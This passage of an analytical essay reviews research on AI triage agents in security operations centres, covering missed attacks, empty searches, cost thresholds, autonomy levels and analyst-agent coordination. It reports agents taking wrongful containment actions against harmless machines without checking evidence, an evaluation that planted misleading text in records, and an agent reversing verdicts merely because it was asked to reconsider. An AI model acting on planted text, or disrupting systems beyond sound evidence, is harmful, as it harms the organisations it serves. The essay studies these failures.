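A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) gives some idea of how much the missing records matter. The simulated company had 200 staff and 35 log sources, and was modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Detection software passed its alerts to a small Gemini model, along with tables showing which people, devices and services belonged together.

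With the tables, the model passed on 30 per cent of all attacks in the simulation to an analyst. Without them, it passed on only 21 per cent, with the same number of false positives, so the practitioners were right that context matters. But the detection software had found 53 per cent of the attacks before triage, so the model dismissed many real attacks even with the tables. A stronger model, Gemini 4, passed on 37 per cent.

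Nightly backups also caused a problem in the simulation, this time for detectors that did not use a language model. Those that ignored the time of day flagged the backups and missed 12 of 14 attacks that copied data in unusual bursts. Canale then added two checks. One compared activity with what was usual for the same account, database table and hour, and the other checked the volume of each copying process. Together they found 29 of the 39 bulk data thefts in the test without adding any false positives.

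This is encouraging, because a fairly simple calculation did what the manager's language model could not, without any information about what a backup was. However, Canale wrote the checks after seeing which attacks the detectors had missed, so a person had already worked out that the hour mattered. An attacker who copied a similar amount of data during the backup might still look normal.

### Missed attacks and empty searches

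An agent can fail to find the right records even when the organisation has them. Tsegai and colleagues studied this with ALERT-BENCH, the test they built to compare five ways of organising an agent's work. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM, whose rules produced the alerts. The agent received one alert at a time, had to search the SIEM for everything else, and could not see the labels showing which alerts came from the attack.

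All five versions were much more likely to miss an attack when their searches found no records. The step-by-step ReAct version dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30.3 per cent when it found some. On harmless alerts, finding records changed the dismissal rate by no more than 2.8 percentage points in any version.

An empty result may mean that nothing happened, but it may also mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. The agents often took it as a reason to close the alert. Across the five versions, investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. Most alerts are harmless, so dismissing one is usually correct, even for a bad reason. Counting only correct verdicts therefore makes this habit look better than it is.

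These figures alone don't prove that the empty searches caused the mistakes, since some attacks may simply leave less to find. Tsegai and colleagues therefore designed AIDA, their system of separate agents, and ran it on the same alerts with the same model and search tools. AIDA divides the work between four components:

1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what evidence to look for. It can make up to five requests in a round.
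2. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches. It records in a shared log whether each one found something, found nothing or failed to run.
3. The Strategist commits itself to a verdict and cites the entries that support it.
4. The Adversary, a language model that sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps.
5. The Judge, also a language model, gives the final verdict or orders another round, up to a limit of three.

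The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs positive evidence of a harmless explanation, or a search thorough enough to justify closing the case. It treats an empty result as an open question.

In one example, an employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes, and the Strategist called it an attack. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside connections, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

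AIDA missed seven of 225 attack alerts (3.1 per cent), compared with 91 for the best of the earlier versions. This improvement must have come from the Strategist's own investigation, not from the debate between the agents. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time changing a wrong verdict of attack to harmless. It never reversed the Strategist's dismissal of a real attack, and it never ordered a second round.

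A smaller test supports this. On 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks, the Strategist alone and the full system each missed four attacks. The Strategist raised five false alarms and the full system raised one, though with so few alerts the overall difference could be due to chance.

The biggest change was in how AIDA searched. Only ten of its 225 attack investigations ran into an empty result, compared with 97 to 208 for the earlier versions. AIDA also searched about twice as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. Many of the earlier mistakes therefore came from how the agents investigated, though someone who saw only the verdicts could easily have blamed a basic inability of AI to understand context.

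Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have helped it. They then tested it unchanged on a second recording with different attacks. It missed one of the 20 attacks among 337 alerts and raised two false alarms. For the missed attack, the Strategist searched for a web path that occurred only once, found nothing except the original alert, and concluded that the alert was harmless. The Adversary and the Judge agreed.

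### What a replayed network leaves out

ALERT-BENCH tests how well an agent finds evidence in logs, but it hardly tests contextual judgement. It labels an alert as an attack if the alert matches an event in a record of the attack, and as harmless otherwise. Of the 1,022 harmless alerts, 981 came from three rules, which reported successful mail logins, encrypted connections and generic network events. An agent could dismiss most of these without knowing anything about the organisation.

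A scan of a company's web server might come from an attacker or from testers the company has hired. The logs could look identical, and the only evidence that the scan was authorised might be a contract in somebody's inbox. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some events remain ambiguous without information about account roles, the purpose of each machine, approved maintenance and recent changes. They suggest giving the Executor extra tools to look up this information, which seems feasible, but they have not tested it.

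Three attack alerts in the recording were truly ambiguous, because their log lines matched harmless ones in everything except the time and a process number. AIDA missed all three. Such cases should be more common where the explanation for an event lies outside the logs, so there is little reason to expect a miss rate as low as 3.1 per cent in a real SOC.

### Suggesting what an analyst should look at

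ContextBuddy (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) is an assistant that learns which information analysts consulted in past investigations and suggests what to look at for a new alert. It is meant to help analysts find the relevant information, on the assumption that a modern SOC already has more than anyone can read.

The researchers had no suitable records of real analysts, so they trained programs to simulate them. These simulated analysts learned by trial and error to classify events from two public datasets, requesting information in groups such as packet counts or the contents of the traffic. ContextBuddy learned to imitate their choices. When the simulated analysts worked with its suggestions, their F1 scores rose by 2.5 per cent on one dataset and 9 per cent on the other.

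Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, also tried ContextBuddy. Each classified four alerts with all the information on screen and four with only ContextBuddy's selection. Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 86.5 per cent with the selection, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

The group gave 45 correct answers out of 52 with help, compared with 34 without it. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from the one alert in each set that showed a harmless event resembling an attack, which nobody had classified correctly without help. The benefit may therefore depend heavily on which alerts the researchers chose.

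In a further round, participants could switch between ContextBuddy's selection and the full information, and accuracy fell back to 65.4 per cent. This round always came last, so they may have been tired. Novices may also do better when the relevant information is selected for them and they cannot switch to the full set, though an experienced analyst might find that restriction infuriating.

"Context" in this study means groups of measurements, not facts about an organisation. Singh and colleagues removed the source and destination addresses so that the software couldn't simply learn which addresses were bad. That was sensible for their experiment, but an analyst needs those addresses to identify whose computer is involved. The study provides modest evidence that filtering information helps beginners, but it doesn't show whether software can pick out the relevant facts about a particular company.

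### Whether context is only a data problem

One could argue that contextual judgement is only access to data the software lacks. The manager's false alarms would probably stop if the model could read the backup schedule. Software at Sophos already counts how often each type of alert leads to an investigation. If an organisation recorded every owner, approved change and exception, a triage agent could look them all up faster than an analyst could remember them.

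Most examples people give of contextual judgement are facts that somebody could write down, and SOCs that complain that their models lack context often haven't supplied those facts. But even with complete records, some decisions would remain, starting with which records to use.

Suppose a tunnel opens on a computer in the university's finance office. The analyst could start from the base rate for all tunnels at the university, for all alerts on finance computers, or for tunnels on finance computers. The last group is most similar to this case, but it may contain only three earlier alerts. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and more data doesn't remove it, because every case belongs to many groups. A rare fact, such as a report that the computer was stolen, raises the same difficulty. It should outweigh the base rate if someone realises that it is relevant to the alert.

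Choosing what is relevant takes judgement, but AI may be able to do it too. AIDA's Strategist found useful records for nearly every attack in its test once its instructions required a proper search. No study here compares analysts and AI at picking out relevant facts about an organisation when both have all the records, so the claim that analysts are better at it remains untested.

Someone also has to notice when a record is missing. If the maintenance calendar has no entry for a large transfer at midnight, perhaps nobody approved it, or perhaps the storage team never fills in the calendar. AIDA can distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed to run, but neither result shows whether a computer was quiet or had stopped sending its logs. An analyst who knows the storage team may guess at once why the calendar has no entry. She could also write this knowledge down, but she would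 first have to realise that the agent needed it.

Records also go out of date, because what is normal changes. In a survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, 15 agreed that keeping up with changes to the network was difficult but necessary for understanding alerts. Axelsson noted that an attacker may also deliberately change what a self-learning detector treats as normal, by gradually training it to accept malicious activity.

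Evidence suggests that people rarely revisit their decisions about what is normal. When a detection rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in a particular circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force after three years.

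An old exclusion may still be justified, since a backup program that was harmless in 2022 may well be harmless now. The study doesn't measure how many exclusions were no longer needed. Its rules are also shared, and a single organisation may maintain its own more carefully. But maintainers were no more likely to remove an exclusion when the rule was the collection's only defence against a technique, which suggests that they were not reviewing the riskiest exclusions first. Of the exclusions based on a file's name or location, 64.1 per cent would also let through a malicious program if an attacker without special privileges gave it the right name.

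Dhananjeyan and Kumaran offer the plausible explanation that adding an exclusion solves an immediate problem, while removing it safely requires knowing why it was added and whether that reason still holds, and nobody is responsible for finding this out. A triage agent could do some of this work by regularly checking old exclusions against the current list of software. It would have much more trouble with an exclusion whose author left the company without recording a reason.

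## Operational intent: deciding what should be done about an alert

An analyst and a triage agent could have the same records, agree that a tunnel has a 30 per cent chance of belonging to an attacker, and still disagree about whether to disconnect the computer. That decision depends on both the probability of an attack and the organisation's operational intent, including which errors and disruptions it will accept. A hospital may leave a suspicious machine running rather than risk switching off a ward's monitors, while a law firm may disconnect it before investigating further and accept the disruption if the alert was false.

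A difference of this kind may explain some of the 34 recommendations that the university's analysts deleted from the Companion's drafts.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the chance that an alert comes from an attack. If the analyst does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of leaving a real attack alone. If she acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong, where C_wrong is the cost of acting against something harmless. She should act when

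p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (C_miss + C_wrong) > C_wrong, so the threshold is

p* = C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss)

The table applies this to two actions, with invented costs.

| Action | Cost if the activity is harmless | Cost of missing an attack | Act above | Expected cost of acting at 30% | Expected cost of doing nothing at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
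| Isolate a laptop | 1 | 20 | about 5% | 0.7 | 6 |
| Stop a payment server | 50 | 20 | about 71% | 35 | 6 |

If the chance of a real attack is 30 per cent on both machines, the analyst should isolate the laptop but leave the payment server running. A missed attack would do the same harm on either machine, but isolating the server by mistake would do more harm than isolating the laptop by mistake.

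Stopping the payment server interrupts payments even when the attack is real, so the cost of a missed attack, C_miss, has to be the damage that stopping the server would prevent, minus the disruption it would cause. Someone who enters the full damage instead will set the threshold too low.

Actions that do little harm when they prove unnecessary are worthwhile at much lower probabilities of attack. In the earlier example of a university tunnel followed by a large transfer, the chance of an attack was about 0.5 per cent, far too low to justify isolating a laptop given the harms assumed here. But if a needless phone call to the owner does 0.05 units of harm on the same scale, and the call would expose a real attack in time to stop it, calling is justified when the chance of an attack is above about 0.25 per cent.

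A disagreement about the chance of an attack affects the response only when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An analyst who puts the chance at 10 per cent and an agent that puts it at 60 per cent would probably file different verdicts, but both should isolate the laptop. For the payment server, estimates of 68 and 74 per cent would lead to opposite actions.

### Why organisations seldom write the costs down

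The formula is simple, but few organisations could supply the numbers it needs. The harm from stopping a server depends on what the server does and when it is stopped. An outage at 3 a.m. on a Sunday may bother nobody, while the same outage on payday could stop thousands of people being paid. A company that monitors other organisations' networks also has to handle its customers' different preferences. One customer may want every suspicious laptop isolated at once, while another may insist on a phone call first.

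Managers may also be reluctant to put the trade-off in writing, because a document that treated a missed attack as only as bad as 20 laptop outages could be embarrassing after a breach. They can more easily say that the SOC should stop attacks without disrupting the business, which leaves the analyst to decide what to do when the SOC can't do both.

The analyst then has to answer for the decision, even if the AI supplied incorrect information, as Banstola and colleagues point out. A mistake may therefore have different consequences for her than for the organisation. For example, she may get a complaint within minutes if she wrongly isolates the finance director's laptop, but nobody may ever find out if she wrongly leaves it connected.

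Suppose these pressures make her treat a wrongful isolation as costing 10 instead of 1. Her threshold rises from about 5 per cent to 33 per cent, so at 30 per cent she leaves the laptop alone, although the organisation's costs favour isolating it. A colleague who was once blamed for missing an attack might make the opposite error and isolate laptops on very little evidence.

An agent is under no such pressure, so it may disagree with both analysts even if all three estimate the same chance of an attack. The agent might apply the organisation's costs more faithfully than either analyst, but only if someone has stated them. Accountability has advantages too, since a person who will have to explain an outage has good reason to find out beforehand what it would cost.

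Managers who can't put a number on the harm an error would do may still be able to say which of several errors would be worse. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used best-worst scaling, which relies on such comparisons, to estimate how serious a wrong answer would be for each of 15,000 test questions. Language models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a mistake would have the most and the least serious consequences. A statistical model then turned these choices into a severity score for each question, and people checked a selection of the results.

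A SOC could show its managers four wrongful shutdowns or missed attacks in the same way. This would probably give a sensible ranking, but setting the threshold requires knowing how many times worse one error is than another. Managers may all agree that a payment outage is worse than an infected laptop without agreeing whether it is twice as bad or 50 times as bad.

### What an agent does without the costs

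An agent that doesn't know how much harm each option could do must still recommend something, so it is likely to default to generic precautions such as escalating the alert, blocking the address or isolating the machine. Security guides often recommend these steps, but their authors can't know what a particular machine does. The steps protect against attacks but can disrupt legitimate work. This is fairly harmless when the agent only drafts a recommendation, but could cause serious disruption when it can act.

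*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models the power to act in 40 simulated incidents each. In each incident, an attacker began with a phishing email and worked towards stealing data. The model had 15 steps to search logs, read emails, isolate machines, block domains, reset accounts and submit a report.

The four models took containment action in 62.5 to 100 per cent of the incidents, and took at least one wrong action in 45 to 82.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 acted in every incident, on average at about the fourth step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted least often and waited until about the eleventh step. All four correctly identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against harmless machines, domains or accounts. Three of the four took most of their actions without first checking trusted evidence about the target.

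Some of this tendency to act was justified, because every incident contained a real attack. The records also included text planted to mislead the agents, which may have led to more wrong actions. All four models are now old, and newer ones may act less readily.

Barnes's scoring shows how hard it is to avoid judging how much harm each kind of error does. A correct containment action earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 0.5, and failing to contain the attack carried no penalty. Leaving aside smaller adjustments, a model raises its expected score by acting whenever its chance of being right is above one in three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took wrong actions in the fewest incidents but had the lowest total score, partly because it acted less. Barnes acknowledges that the total score isn't enough to decide whether a model is ready for use. A SOC that runs payment servers might well rank the four models differently.

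The obvious remedy is to tell the agent how serious each error is. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models use such information. They gave models exam questions that they could answer or decline. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost L points, with L stated in the prompt. Answering scores better on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L), the same threshold as before. The threshold is about 9 per cent for a penalty of 0.1 and 99 per cent for a penalty of 100.

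The models hardly changed their behaviour as the penalty rose, and they almost never declined. Telling them to base the decision on their own confidence made very little difference. The researchers then replaced each model's decision with the one the formula gave for its reported confidence. On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' scores. But every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The models' reported confidence was evidently too high for even a correct rule to work well.

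This result comes closer to showing a cognitive asymmetry than most of the evidence from SOCs, because the models were given the relevant goal and failed to act on it. However, no people took the test, and analysts might also struggle to adjust properly to a penalty of 100. The result therefore shows a weakness in the models but not a difference between models and people.

Newer models are not reliably better at this kind of decision. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on questions with different penalties for wrong answers, half of which the models should have declined. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most answerable questions correctly, 75 per cent, but scored only 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for the penalties. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62 per cent correctly but had the highest score, 0.82, largely because it was better at declining. Longer reasoning produced more correct answers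 but also led models to answer more questions they should have declined.

Neither study used security alerts, but both give a SOC good reason to keep the cost threshold in ordinary software and use the model to gather evidence and estimate the chance of an attack. Someone would still have to check those estimates against what the alerts turned out to be, which is difficult when a SOC seldom learns whether the alerts it closes were attacks.

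### Automatic containment in a simulation

Canale tested what happens when software acts on a model's verdicts. The experiment, published in November 2026, used 73 attacks on the simulated company described earlier and compared three policies:

- A person reviewed every alert, after a delay that depended on working hours.
- Software isolated the account, machine or service at once if the model called the alert malicious with at least 80 per cent confidence. It closed alerts that the model called benign and sent the rest to a person.
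- A stricter version of the automatic policy required 95 per cent confidence before it isolated anything.

Human review contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and required 76 reviews a day. The first automatic policy contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes and required six reviews a day. It took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity. In one example of such an error, the software isolated an engineer who was dealing with an incident.

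Automatic containment was much faster on the attacks it stopped, but it stopped about half as many, mainly because the model had closed some real attacks as benign and nobody reviewed them. The two medians also cover different sets of attacks, and the automatic policy may have caught the ones easiest to recognise. The detection software had missed nearly half of the attacks before triage, which accounts for most of those that human review failed to contain.

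The comparison may make the human reviewers look better than they are, because Canale reports how long they took but not how often they made mistakes. Real analysts with 76 alerts to review each day would presumably make some.

The stricter policy took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. It dropped about two actions a day compared with the first automatic policy, and roughly two-thirds of those would have been correct. Whether this is an improvement depends on the costs. With the invented figures above, an action is worth taking if its chance of being correct is above about 5 per cent for a laptop, or about 71 per cent for a payment server. Dropping actions that are right two-thirds of the time would therefore be a mistake for the laptop and a slight improvement for the payment server.

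These figures only illustrate the point, because the simulation was so short that the two policies probably differed by a single wrongful action. All 73 attacks also came within a day and a half, so in a real SOC a much larger share of automatic actions would probably affect harmless activity. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

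### Tying a confidence score to costs

Many security tools show analysts a confidence score without indicating how high it should be before they act. An analyst may reasonably think 20 per cent is low and close the alert, even if the organisation would want to investigate anything above 10 per cent.

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) simulated the effect of building the relative harm of each kind of error into the display. They used UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic with known attacks, and treated each record as an alert that an analyst must either escalate or close. Two fairly simple machine-learning models, a logistic regression and a random forest, estimated the chance that each record was an attack. They assumed that a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a needless escalation, which gives an escalation threshold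 of 1 ÷ 11, or about 9.1 per cent.

They then compared three rules, each meant to represent how analysts would respond to a particular display:

- With only a predicted label on the screen, analysts escalate at 50 per cent or more.
- With a raw confidence score, they wait until it reaches 70 per cent.
- With a corrected score and a recommendation based on the costs, they escalate at 9.1 per cent or more.

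Calibration produces the corrected score by adjusting a model's estimates so that, for example, about 20 per cent of alerts scored at 20 per cent are attacks.

| Model | Rule | Missed attacks | Needless escalations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Label only, 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score, 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Cost-based, 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
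| Random forest | Label only, 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw score, 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Cost-based, 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The cost-based rule did far better with both models. Chowdhury and Tanvir report that it also did better when they varied the cost ratio from 5:1 to 20:1. The raw score was sometimes worse than the label alone, but with the random forest it led to a slightly lower total cost.

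No analysts took part, so the study can't show that people would follow the recommendation, or that those given a raw score would wait for it to reach 70 per cent. It proposes an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners to test this, but the experiment has not been run. The simulation mostly confirms the arithmetic. If a missed attack counts as ten times worse than a needless escalation, a rule that uses that weighting should lead to less total harm than one that ignores it.

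It is also unclear how much calibration contributed, because the cost-based rule changed both the score and the threshold. Another safeguard escalated any alert with a corrected score between 45 and 55 per cent, because the model was considered uncertain in that range. It had no effect, since the 9.1 per cent threshold had already escalated all of those alerts.

In practice, some needless escalations do more harm than others. With the random forest, the cost-based rule sent about 18,000 harmless records for further investigation, roughly 6,000 more than the label-only rule. The first needless escalation of a shift may waste 15 minutes, but the hundredth may do much more harm by delaying work on a real attack. A fixed cost of 1 doesn't reflect this difference, so a SOC would need to raise its threshold when the queue became too long for its staff.

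Chowdhury and Tanvir recognise that costs can change with the importance of the machine, the current threat and other circumstances, and suggest that future versions adjust for this. That would make the rule more realistic, but someone would have to supply the changing costs.

### Five levels of autonomy

Another approach is to decide in advance how much an AI system may do without human approval. Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy for SOCs, modelled on those for self-driving cars. Each level corresponds to a score between 0 and 1.

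| Level | Autonomy score | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Analysts investigate and respond by hand |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | AI ranks alerts and suggests steps, and analysts decide |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | AI handles routine detection and prepares responses, but critical actions need approval |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | AI carries out defined tasks, while analysts supervise and handle exceptions |
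| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | AI runs most of the process, while analysts audit it and set policy |

The score comes from a formula:

autonomy = 1 − (w₁ × complexity + w₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

Complexity, risk and trust all run from 0 to 1, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is. Suppose both weights are 0.5, complexity is 0.4 and risk is 0.8. If trust is 0.2, the autonomy score is 0.52, so the system needs approval for critical actions. If trust rises to 0.5, the score becomes 0.7 and the system can carry out defined tasks under supervision.

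Mohsin and colleagues also rate the trust various tasks require, but only as high, medium or low. Blocking a known malicious address needs high trust because the AI would do it almost alone. Sorting phishing emails with human review needs medium trust. Investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw needs only low trust because people would do most of the work. They don't say what score counts as high or how an organisation should choose the weights.

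The formula also gives some odd results. With both weights at 0.5 and trust at 0.9, even a task of maximum complexity and risk scores 0.9, which is Level 4. With both weights at 1 and trust at 0, the same task scores −1, which is outside the scale. The formula is more useful as a rough guide to what should influence autonomy than as a way to calculate it.

Their case study shows how a team might move through the levels. In the port exercises with CyberAlly, attackers targeted depth sensors in the shipping channel, a conveyor belt for loading ore and an autonomous train. At first, analysts checked everything the assistant produced. As it proved accurate, they let it work at Level 2 on phishing and alerts, and then at Level 3 on some low-risk tasks. Mohsin and colleagues report that the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes.

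This makes gradual promotion look workable, but it doesn't test the formula. The paper reports no trust or autonomy scores from the exercises and no comparison with a team that used different levels. It also doesn't count wrongful actions, although it mentions that analysts reversed some unintended blocks. In the train scenario, CyberAlly isolated industrial controllers after detecting abnormal commands. At a real port, isolating them unnecessarily could stop the train, so the number of these errors would matter as much as the time saved.

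A deeper problem is that the formula uses a single number for risk. It would reduce the AI's autonomy both when an attack is spreading fast and when the alert involves a payment server, because both situations are high-risk. But a fast-spreading attack is a reason to let the AI act at once, since delay allows more damage, while the possible harm from wrongly shutting down a payment server is a reason to make it wait. To tell these situations apart, the organisation needs separate figures for the harm from a missed attack and the harm from a wrongful action, which it usually hasn't written down.

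Fixed levels therefore assume that someone has already judged how much harm a wrong decision would do. In Mohsin and colleagues' example of Level 2, the software starts to isolate an infected machine automatically but waits for approval if the machine is a critical server or the account has special privileges. This rule is sensible, but the difficult decision is which servers to call critical, and the levels don't help with that.

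The objection is weaker for actions whose consequences hardly vary. Blocking a known malicious address seldom disrupts anyone and is easy to reverse, so a fixed rule may be good enough. It is harder to write a rule for shutting down a payroll server, because a shutdown that is acceptable on most nights could be disastrous the night before payday. An organisation could set different rules for different dates, but someone responsible for payroll would have to agree to those rules and answer for them if they turned out to be wrong.

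## Coordination: what analysts and AI need to know about each other

Even if an organisation writes a good rule for its payroll server, an analyst and a triage agent can still get in each other's way. The agent may recommend isolating a laptop the analyst cleared ten minutes ago, or the analyst may assume the agent checked something it didn't. The claim that analysts and AI are hard to coordinate relies on the premise that each must be able to predict and question the other. Whether that is true depends on what coordination involves.

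### Working together, handing over and agreeing

Coordination means adjusting what one does to what a partner is doing or is about to do. Gary Klein, who had earlier studied the fire commanders, set two conditions for a joint activity with Feltovich and other colleagues in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004). The parties must intend to work together, and what each does must depend on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not engaged in a joint activity, because neither's playing depends on the other's.

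By this standard, an analyst is delegating when she gives an agent a queue of phishing reports and reads the results the next morning. She has to specify the job and check the outcome, but neither of them adjusts to what the other does in between.

Agreement is also different from coordination. An analyst and an agent may both judge a tunnel benign without exchanging any information. They can also coordinate while they disagree. If the analyst thinks the tunnel is benign and the agent is uncertain, she can ask what the laptop did in the previous hour, and the answer may be enough to decide what to do next.

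The university's analysts mostly started the Companion, waited, and then used or discarded its draft. This was closer to delegation than collaboration. They were happy to work this way on a large share of their tickets, so many alerts may need very little coordination.

That is fortunate, because coordination takes time. Klein and colleagues describe the time spent waiting for a partner, explaining things at a handover, changing direction after new instructions, and working out what went wrong when several parties were involved. On a ten-minute ticket, a few minutes of this could cancel out the time the agent saves.

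### Four requirements for joint work

In a companion paper, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) list four requirements: a shared commitment to the task, mutual predictability, the ability to redirect one another, and common ground. They describe how people meet these requirements and then ask what software would need to do.

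They call the shared commitment, which is usually unspoken, a Basic Compact. Each party puts some of its own short-term goals aside, helps repair misunderstandings, and tells the others if it is dropping out. For example, suppose Bob wants to follow Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If Alice doesn't know he is following, she may run a light and lose him. If he turns off without telling her, she may circle back to look for him.

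An agent may not be able to commit itself as Alice can, but developers can build much of the same behaviour into it. Reporting failure is probably the most useful part. If a log search fails to run, the agent should report that, as AIDA does, rather than write that it found nothing. The analyst, in turn, should record her actions where the agent can look. If she gets an account disabled but doesn't record it there, the agent may recommend disabling it again on the next alert.

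In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into such a compact. They expected that any agents that joined teams would act like a young child or a novice, taking language literally and missing nuance. Language models handle nuance much better than the software of 2004 did, so this part of their argument is now dated.

Predictability is harder, because people often predict a colleague by imagining what they would do in the colleague's place, and this doesn't usually work with machines. Software that adapts to its user can also become less predictable. An analyst at the university who wrote a personal prompt probably knew what to expect from the Companion, but a colleague who took over the ticket might not know that the analyst had told the Companion to stop looking once it found an innocent explanation.

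People need to see what an agent is doing to redirect it. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) therefore treats visibility and redirection as the two characteristics designers must build in from the start. When the Companion assessed the suspected SQL injection at the university, a researcher could see that it had relied on the rule's description, told it to check the traffic, and got a better verdict. People can also redirect an agent through a standing policy, such as one that forbids it to isolate payment servers without approval. Ideally the agent could also redirect the analyst, for example by pointing out a second alert from the same laptop just before she closes the ticket, but an agent that only writes a report when asked cannot do this.

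Common ground is what partners both know, and know that the other knows. It overlaps with what psychologists call a shared mental model, meaning compatible pictures of the task and of who will do what. A fact that the analyst and the agent both have is common ground only if the analyst can count on the agent having it.

Klein and colleagues divide common ground into what the partners bring to the task, what has happened since they started, and the current state of the work. For a tunnel ticket, examples might be that students often open tunnels, that a colleague phoned the laptop's owner an hour ago, and that the laptop is now switched off. The Companion lacked the first kind on the tunnel tickets and the second on the tickets where someone had already disabled the account it flagged.

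Partners can have common ground without knowing or thinking the same things. Klein and colleagues argue that different points of view may even improve a team's performance, because its members have to reconcile them. An analyst and an agent can therefore coordinate despite judging an alert differently, but the difference becomes an obstacle when neither can tell that it exists, or when they notice it but can't work out where it comes from.

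### Hidden assumptions and unstated judgements

In one flight simulation that Klein and colleagues describe, researchers simulated a fuel leak in one wing to test an airline crew. The crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain realised that a real leak would make the plane handle differently, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The plane was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

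Klein and colleagues found the same pattern in several other incidents. One person wrongly believes that a partner knows something. The partner doesn't realize he is supposed to know it, so he doesn't ask. The first person takes this silence as confirmation and misreads the partner's next actions.

This could easily happen in triage. Suppose an analyst knows that a laptop now belongs to the payroll office and assumes the agent has seen this in the device register, but the register still lists the previous user, a student. The agent's draft reports no unusual activity, which is true for a student's laptop, but the analyst takes it to mean that the activity is normal for payroll. Both have reasoned sensibly, and a cleverer agent might not catch the mistake either, because its records contain no obvious gap.

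The remedy there is to state the fact. It is much harder to repair a disagreement when the analyst can't state what she has noticed:

1. The analyst looks at a login and feels that something is wrong, but can't say what.
2. She tells the agent to look again. Her message contains a doubt but no fact, so the agent has nothing in particular to search for.
3. The agent repeats much the same searches, or changes its verdict because she seems to expect it to.
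4. If the verdict changes, she can't easily tell whether the agent has found something or has only repeated her own doubt back to her.

The change of verdict in step 3 is a realistic danger. When Tsegai and colleagues had an agent review its own decisions, it reversed many of them without retrieving any new records, and most of the reversals were wrong. No analyst was involved, but the experiment shows that asking an agent to reconsider can be enough to change its verdict.

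A human colleague would also struggle with "look again", but one who had handled the same noisy rule for months might look at the login and notice the same oddity without either of them describing it. If the analyst's knowledge is merely unstated, which Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, a good question from the agent may be enough to get the analyst to state it.

An analyst can also have trouble anticipating the agent's errors. She may know that a new colleague tends to forget the address-lease log, so she checks that step. She can also assume that a colleague who can trace an address through four systems is unlikely to invent one. The Companion traced an address through four systems and also invented one. Its success with the difficult parts of a ticket was a poor guide to its reliability on the easy parts, so the analyst had to either check every line or risk missing an error.

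Agents have some regular weaknesses that analysts can learn. For instance, the Companion relied too heavily on VirusTotal in at least two cases. But analysts can learn from errors only if they discover them, and some of what they learn may stop being true whenever someone changes the model or its instructions.

### Why neither side can fully explain itself

Full explanations would remove much of this difficulty, but people are not very good at giving them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misreported the causes of their own judgements. In one, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had made a difference.

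Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a judgement by giving a plausible cause, rather than by observing what went on in their minds. An analyst may likewise say she closed a ticket because the address had a clean reputation, when she really closed it because the last ten tickets like it were harmless.

Some of what people say about their thinking is still useful. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon later argued that people are more reliable when they say what they are attending to as they work than when asked for their reasons afterwards. A SOC that wants to know which cues an analyst uses would therefore do better to record her comments during an investigation than to add a "reason" box to the closing form.

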